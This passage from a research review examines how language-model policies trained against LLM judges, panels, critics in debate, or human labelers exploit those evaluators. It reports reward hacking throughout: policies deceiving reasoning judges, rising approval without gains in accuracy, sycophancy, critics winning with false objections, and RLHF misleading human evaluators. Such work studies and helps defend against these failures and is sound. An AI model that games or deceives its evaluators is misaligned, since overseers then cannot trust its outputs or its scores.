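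Accuracy sometimes improves when a judge supplies the labels. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) also used DPO on GSM8K, and its policy's accuracy rose by 7.7% with a strong judge's scores and 1.5% with the policy's own scores, but fell by 0.1% with random scores. The policy's own scores were slightly negatively correlated with the strong judge's. DPO can therefore improve maths accuracy somewhat when the judge can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it may help little when a model judges itself.

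### Larger judges and panels

Zhou next asked whether judges that were not used in the training would catch the mistakes the trained policy had learned to make.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
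| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the panel did best. Over three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

Training on the panel's verdicts did not change the policy's accuracy, but it taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

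Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer responds to how plausible an answer looks, and that different judges find the same things plausible. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. All three accept 36.5% of wrong answers, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated, because they all tend to accept the plausible ones. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the share accepted by all three rises to 73%.

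Zhou proves a general version of this under two assumptions. Each judge must be more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, and the judges' verdicts must be independent among equally plausible answers. Under these assumptions, making wrong answers look more plausible can't lower the panel's false-positive rate. This holds for unanimity, majority voting and any other rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

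The measurements partly support this account. If the three judges' mistakes were unrelated, the panel's false-positive rate would equal the product of their individual rates. Before training, that product was 24%, but the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers. After training, the product was 47% and the panel accepted 55%. The judges' mistakes therefore overlapped, but by the end the panel failed mainly because each judge individually accepted so many wrong answers. The overlap also doesn't prove that the judges were all misled by plausibility, since some questions may be harder for every model.

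Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the second explanation. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty explained 7% of that shortfall in the main analysis and at most about a third in finer ones. Better weighting of the votes recovered no more than 11% of the shortfall.

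However, judges do not all share the same signal to the same extent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, with an error correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. A panel that mixes strong and weak judges therefore provides more independent information, although its majority vote in that study was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). Neither study tested the harder case of answers from a policy that had trained against the panel.

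Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, a strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The trained model then replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before training, although it answered 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked that phrase. A majority vote of five judges did almost as much damage. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the share of refusals.

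### A judge that answers first

The false-positive rate was high even though Zhou's standard prompt told the judge to "solve the problem independently". It was still 71.9% with a firmer version that also told the judge to reject when uncertain.

Changing the order of the steps lowered the false-positive rate to 1.2%. The judge still saw the policy's answer, but it had to write down its own answer in a fixed form before comparing the two, and it could accept only if they matched. This test had about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one mistake, but a larger test gave a similar rate. On all 1,319 questions, Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. At those rates, the formula gives the original policy an approval of about 21%, almost exactly its accuracy.

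Zhou concludes that seeing an answer biases the judge towards it, an effect called anchoring. Once the judge has committed to an answer, well-presented working can no longer change its verdict.

The same method also works as a training signal. Zhou repeated the DPO loop three times with labels from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, so the new labels prevented false approval but didn't improve the policy's maths. In three further runs with Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, approval matched accuracy almost exactly. One of the three had shown no inflation under the ordinary judge either, which weakens this evidence. The Qwen judge could also reason for up to 2,048 tokens, against 256 for the ordinary judge, which may have helped.

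### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that answers first can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions:

f ≤ 1 − s

Here s is the judge's accuracy when it works alone. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ. But the judge that Zhou only told to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times the ceiling, so it can't have been relying on an independent solution.

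The experiment favoured the remedy, because the same model was right 93% of the time as a judge, when it was allowed to reason, and 20% of the time as a policy, when it was not. A developer training a model on problems at the limit of its ability does not have this advantage. If the judge can solve only 30% of the problems, the ceiling is 70%, and the judge will also reject most right answers. When the policy and the judge are the same model, they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

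In Zhou's programming experiment, the effect of having judges write their own solutions first depended on the judge's ability. The gap after choosing the best of 16 programs fell from 38 points to 23 for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Lin, Wei and colleagues had found a similar threshold with 11 models in *Do Before You Judge* (2025). On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, using the judge's own answer as a reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that got more than about half the questions right. The researchers expect the threshold to differ between tasks.

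*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy on ordinary programming tasks, again by selection rather than training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in batches of eight, and the two best-scoring programs became the starting point for the next batch. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel did two runs per task and counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

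| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did, and cited it as a reason to give full marks. When the judge had to write its own program first, it wrote a correct one, and the problem disappeared.

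In the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, so selection favoured programs with the same fault. One run ended with programs that passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's score, while the evaluation score was 0.99. A policy trained with this kind of judge can therefore learn the judge's mistakes instead of persuasive presentation.

As a simple precaution, Gozel suggests having the judge solve some sample tasks and checking its solutions before relying on it. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. As an ordinary judge, Haiku gave high scores to only four faulty programs out of 96. Neither model ever solved the duration task. Three attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Although Opus failed the interval task twice in this check, the remedy worked in both runs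 because the solution Opus committed to happened to be right.

Few developers seem to make the judge answer the problem before it sees the candidate answer. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups for tasks of this kind in eight widely used evaluation packages, and none did this. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, an approach that left the judge's false-positive rate at 71.9% in Zhou's study.

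A judge that often doesn't know the answer can still be useful if it is allowed to abstain. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and rewarded the policy for giving the most common one, or for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. The samples were fixed in advance, so training couldn't influence them. Models trained this way, without a judge or answer key, scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the key. Answering "I don't know" earned half marks, so the models gained mainly by learning when to abstain and learned few new facts.

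### Extending the remedy to open-ended writing

Matching works when the answer is a number or a program that tests can check. Two good summaries of the same article may not share a sentence, so a judge can't reject a summary just for differing from its own. Zhou leaves this case to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric instead of an answer.

False approval does occur in open-ended tasks. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models by reinforcement learning, using the grade each model gave itself as the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's grades rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its score on ROUGE, a crude measure of quality that counts words shared with a reference summary, was about 0.05. A version trained on ROUGE itself reached about 0.20. The self-grading model could raise its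 reward just by writing a higher grade, which is easier than misleading a judge that scores the text separately.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of the remedy on open-ended tasks in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had 11 open models choose between pairs of answers to general requests and counted how often the models' choices matched people's.

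| What the judge had besides the two answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% |
| Its own answer, written first | 73.3% |
| Its own criteria and its own answer | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with detailed instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Having the judge write its own answer first helped by one point, which is within the margin of error. In maths, the verdict depends on whether the output matches the judge's answer, but here the judge only considers its answer before forming an overall impression, which anchoring can still affect. Writing criteria in advance, the closest this experiment came to Zhou's committed rubric, added little more.

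A stronger model's answers helped more when they were used for judging as well as training. Shi's team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, then used DPO with the policy as its own judge. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 73.1% when the judge could consult DeepSeek's answers and 67.5% when it could not. For a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage was large in coding and maths but smaller in creative tasks. LLM judges produced these win rates, and the tasks have no hidden answer key, so the experiment can't rule out a milder form of the inflation that Zhou measured. The method also needs a stronger model to write the reference answers.

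*J-Zero* (2026) tries to avoid that dependence by training the judge along with the policy, on pairs whose labels don't come from the judge. One kind of pair contains an answer the policy wrote in a single attempt and one it had extra help to improve, and the improved answer is labelled as better. As in Geng's delta learning, the label depends on how the answers were produced, so a persuasive answer can't change it. But the label is wrong whenever the extra help made the answer worse.

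## Stronger judges: written reasoning and debate

Having the judge answer first worked in Zhou's maths experiment but did little for open-ended requests. For these, a developer can try a larger judge or have the judge reason in writing before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Larger judges only delayed over-optimisation. Some of the reasoning judges seemed to prevent it, but reading the policies' outputs cast doubt on this.

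The policies in this study learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rather than DPO. GRPO trains on outputs the policy generates during training and uses each one's score, whereas DPO uses only which of two outputs is better, and those outputs can be generated before training.

The results probably also apply to online DPO, which performed about as well as GRPO in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. They are a weaker guide to offline DPO, because offline training doesn't score new outputs and reinforce the ones with high scores. An offline policy can still drift towards outputs absent from the preference data, as in the 2024 over-optimisation experiments. The number of training steps before a decline is specific to GRPO and its settings.

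### One trusted judge and many small ones

As in Gao's experiment, the verdicts of one large model served as the ground truth. This judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from Tülu 3's preference data on a scale of 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges.

The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. Those with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to eight billion parameters, first learned to imitate both the written reasoning and the scores of gpt-oss-120b. They then had a round of reinforcement learning with this reward, where s is the trusted judge's score and ŝ the small judge's:

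reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

When the trusted judge scores an answer 8, the reward is 0.95 if the small judge scores it 6 and 0.56 if the small judge scores it 2. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format.

Liu's team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies against these judges. At intervals during training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 unseen prompts.

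### Larger judges delay the decline

The policies trained with non-reasoning judges, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all ended up over-optimised. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later.

Two common precautions did not prevent the decline either. The researchers gave the 14B judge a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, and the policies still over-optimised. They also trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge with four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b fell at every strength.

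Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of judge size on school maths, where the damage can be measured exactly with an answer key. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO against judges that saw each solution but no reference answer. The table shows results for the policy with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of 200 test problems before training.

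| Training judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 60% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21% | 59% | 94% |

Within the Qwen family, a larger judge did less damage, but even the 7B judge accepted more answers without any gain in accuracy. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the three largest judges gave very different results. Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training were generally less prone to this failure.

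The policy also finished at about 33% when Wang rewarded it according to the answer key, so the judges did not cause its failure to improve. They are a likely cause of the large falls, which did not occur with the key. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the key raised its accuracy by about five points, while no judge produced a detectable gain.

### High scores from reasoning judges

When the 4B and 8B judges in Liu's experiments reasoned before scoring, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly and did not fall. With a 1.7B judge that reasoned, the scores still declined, though less than with a 1.7B judge that did not.

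The researchers then checked 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the policy got its high score by deceiving the judges instead of serving the user. The trusted judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behaviour.

The same eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. That was above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and maths. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost level with o3, and it had also learned to deceive. For the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is instructed to write its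 own answer before judging, so that instruction is not enough to prevent deception when the judge has no exact answer to match.

Here, unlike in Gao's experiment, the trusted judge's score rose even though people would reject the outputs. Reading a few dozen outputs would have revealed the problem, but a developer who relied on gpt-oss-120b and the benchmark would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved it.

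### Agreement on a test set is a poor guide

Before using a judge, developers usually test how often its verdicts match trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. Liu's team measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Its scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
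| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement produced over-optimised policies, while a 4B judge with lower agreement produced policies that kept improving. The 4B judge and the 8B judge trained without imitation had almost the same agreement but opposite results.

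Longer reasoning also helped. The team trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning of different lengths. Agreement was 79.9 for the version whose reasoning averaged 43 tokens, 86.0 for 200 tokens and 89.3 for 982 tokens. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge over-optimised most severely, and those trained with the longest-reasoning judge earned the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b.

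The best-scoring policy got its score by deceiving its judges, so these comparisons don't show which small judge was most useful to people. One plausible explanation for the score is that a small judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so whatever fools the small judge fools the large one too. The other small judges would have different weaknesses, and outputs that exploit those might not fool gpt-oss-120b.

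A fixed test can mislead because the judge scores different outputs during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, during RLHF, a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which may look nothing like the answers in a benchmark. Some fixed tests still help in choosing a judge. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict results in best-of-N sampling, where the policy doesn't change. In RLHF, the result also depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

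*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example of judges that score similarly on benchmarks but differ in use. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to reason about preferences, were within a point of each other on three judging benchmarks. Each was then used as the judge in reinforcement learning of the same Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

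Lai's team traced the difference to verdicts that were correct but made for bad reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and a judge rightly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy that learns from such a judge could write more bullet points without becoming kinder. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, so these figures depend on another LLM judge.

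The same RRM-32B had done well as a labeller for DPO. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced it, reports that DPO on RRM-32B's labels raised a Qwen2.5-7B model's Arena-Hard score from 18.3 to 55.4, while GPT-4o's labels raised it to 51.9. A fixed set of pairs may have given the policy fewer chances to exploit bad reasons than Lai's reinforcement learning did. Alternatively, the policy may have learned some of the same faults without the benchmark's judge detecting them.

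### When evaluation judges share the weakness

A separate evaluation judge offers little protection if it shares the training judge's weaknesses, as with length bias in self-rewarding training. GPT-4.1 was not used to train Liu's policies, comes from a different model family than the Qwen judges, and compared answers instead of scoring them, but the Llama policy's outputs misled it too.

Judges can also make the same mistakes as the models they evaluate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each of several developers to grade other models' answers. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

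Better judges reduce these problems but don't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate of eight judges were much less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger ones, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Asking a judge several times adds little. Repeated votes by Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and by Kohli's formula, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as one.

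Shared errors can also make a small difference between two policies look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring them turned an uncertain result into a statistically significant one in up to 28% of comparisons. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how judges' errors overlap. For a trained policy, those examples should include its recent outputs, since a judge's errors on older answers may be quite different.

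### Letting a second model argue back

A judge may miss a flaw that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. If a true objection is easier to defend than a false claim, better debaters should help the judge find the truth.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this with a modified form of DPO in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model read a short story and argued for different answers to a multiple-choice question about it, one right and one wrong but tempting. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgements of earlier debates, couldn't see the story except for the quotations that the debaters chose. Each debater gave an opening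 speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

To create a preference pair, the researchers had a debater write two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. They continued each version to the end and recorded the judge's confidence in that side, C₁ for the first speech and C₂ for the second, averaging over versions where a speech led to more than one ending. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Arnesen's team used the difference in confidence to set a target probability:

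target = σ(7 × (C₁ − C₂))

With confidences of 80% and 60%, the target is 80%. With 62% and 60%, it is 53%, so the pair has little influence on training. The modified loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards give the target probability. In the first case, training stops widening the reward margin at 1.4, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it indefinitely. A small added term also raises the probability of the better speech. In a trial round, two other versions that used the judge's confidence won 67% and 71% of debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO, and the chosen version narrowly beat both.

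For comparison, the researchers trained a single persuader to argue, with no opponent, for an assigned answer that was right half the time. They also tested the same persuader in two other arrangements. In one, the judge scored arguments for each side separately and the researchers averaged the results. In the other, the judge read both sides together. The table gives the judge's accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over models from different stages of training.

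| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One persuader | 68% |
| A persuader for each side, scored separately | 72% |
| A persuader for each side, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, even though they were rewarded for winning, not for being right. After the persuader was trained, the judge sided with it about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

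Most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. Persuaders who never saw each other's arguments came within two points of debaters who did, and debates with only one speech per side were just as informative. The debaters seem to have gained little from rebutting each other.

Having an opponent changed what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while persuaders quoted less and repeated themselves more. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the persuaders (0.51). The persuaders had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge. Comparing rankings with a second judge would not have exposed Liu's policies, which deceived judges they had not trained against.

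In these experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge only because they could read the story. Their advantage might not carry over to questions where a judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. The study also measured the judge's accuracy, not whether training on the judge's verdicts would improve a policy's answers.

### Training the policy that answers

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that second question at Google DeepMind, using reinforcement learning on competition-style maths problems. A model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and the same model, acting as a critic, argued that each one was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received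 a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between the judge alone and the answer key. That gain was only two points, but the critic also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas with the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the two points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

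Written reasoning did not protect the judge when the judge worked alone. During training, its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A policy may therefore be able to change how carefully a judge reasons, as well as what it concludes.

In early debate runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain subtle errors. According to Kenton's team, a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with false objections.

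The DeepMind researchers also had the judge compare two solutions, as it would when labelling data for DPO. Without a critic, the policy exploited the judge even faster than when the judge assessed one solution. The researchers used reinforcement learning, so the speed may differ in DPO, but the judge's tendency to prefer a solution for reasons other than correctness would affect the labels in the same way. They have not yet tested debate training on tasks without an answer key, where they expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect.

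### When a critic improves the labels

A developer could also use a critic just to label outputs, without training it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming and logic puzzles and five pairs of models, each with a stronger model arguing before a weaker judge. Adding a critic to the solver's defence improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of argument after one independent criticism brought no additional improvement.

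In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic. Elasky's team did not train a policy on the improved labels.

For questions whose answers no program can check, recent results are less encouraging for LLM judges than for human ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, compared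 with around 50% after an exchange with a single persuader.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven LLM judges did not significantly improve accuracy, whether they discussed the question or only voted. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

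## Human preferences as the training signal, alone and combined with a judge's

A developer who distrusts LLM judges can have people choose the preferred outputs instead. That alone doesn't prevent over-optimisation, since people had labelled all the pairs in the 2024 DPO experiments where win rates rose and then fell. Human labels may still change which errors a policy learns to exploit, and even a small number could help to correct a judge.

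### The same training with three kinds of label

For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues built a cheap simulator of human feedback and checked it against real feedback. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, and asked crowdworkers to choose the better answer in each pair. They also collected labels from two substitutes for the crowdworkers. One was a single GPT-4 prompt, set to give the same verdict every time. The other was a pool of 13 prompts for three OpenAI models, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency.

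They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimised against it with PPO, best-of-N sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-N outputs. They ran DPO only on the noisy simulated labels, so the curves described here come from other methods. On those labels, DPO's win rate equalled PPO's.

With either human labels or the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall.

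However, the labeller that supplied the training labels also measured the results (the pool did so without the random flips). The third curve therefore shows that GPT-4 kept rating policies trained on its own preferences favourably. To find out what people preferred, the researchers asked crowdworkers to compare some of the models' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

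| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy pool's labels | 43% |
| PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels | 50% |
| Best-of-16 sampling with human labels | 51% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |

GPT-4's labels helped, but human labels produced nearly twice the improvement. People judged only one version of the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, from step 30, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have liked later versions less. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1024 sampling well above PPO, while people ranked PPO first when both methods used human labels.

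Quality did not fall with GPT-4's labels because they are more consistent than people's, which makes them much easier for a reward model to copy. Dubois and colleagues found that a single verdict differed from the majority of three others by the same labeller 35% of the time for people and 10% for GPT-4. When they randomly flipped 25% of GPT-4's labels, best-of-N sampling did over-optimise.

Noisy labels can leave a reward model with errors that a policy can exploit, even though independent noise in a score did not reduce true quality in Gao's simple case. The reward model learns from a limited number of labels, and the errors it learns from them stay the same while the policy trains against it. When two answers are closely matched, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the signal in each, so the reward model needs about four times as many labels for the same precision. A consistent judge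 therefore helps the reward model match the judge's preferences more closely, but does not bring those preferences closer to people's.

### Do people reward agreement?

Human approval is an imperfect measure of what serves people. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its causes in 15,000 human-labelled pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being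 equal.

The researchers then tested people on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was deliberately hard, because a preference model had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

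Sharma's team also studied the effects of optimising a model for such preferences, using best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The preference model came from Claude 2's training and had learned from both human and AI labels. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-N sampling with the same preference model made repeating the user's mistakes less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so preferences were not its only source.

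More recent evidence suggests that the effect of human labels depends on who does the labelling and what they judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM grade how far answers in three human-labelled datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claims were valid. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

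| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. The 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is the worrying figure. Community Alignment, a project designed to study differences in values, used annotators from five countries, who slightly favoured disagreement with invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these labels, so the effect on a policy is uncertain. It could learn to agree more generally even from pairs in which agreement was right.

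Replacing people with a judge doesn't remove this pressure. In the same study, Claude Opus wrote judging rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the instructions for writing it had not mentioned sycophancy. For each of 20 values, the team used GRPO to train a Llama model with three billion parameters, once with a rubric that favoured the value and once with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The gap was small but still growing, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. The researchers had picked values that were likely to show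 the effect. When they picked values at random, the rate rose for some and fell for others.

### Training that misleads human evaluators

Agreeing with people is only one way a model can win their approval without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether people became worse at spotting a model's mistakes after the model was trained with RLHF. They used PPO to train two models, each with seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

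For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a third, so they imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

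The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. For 250 questions from each task, they checked answers the model gave before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
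| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

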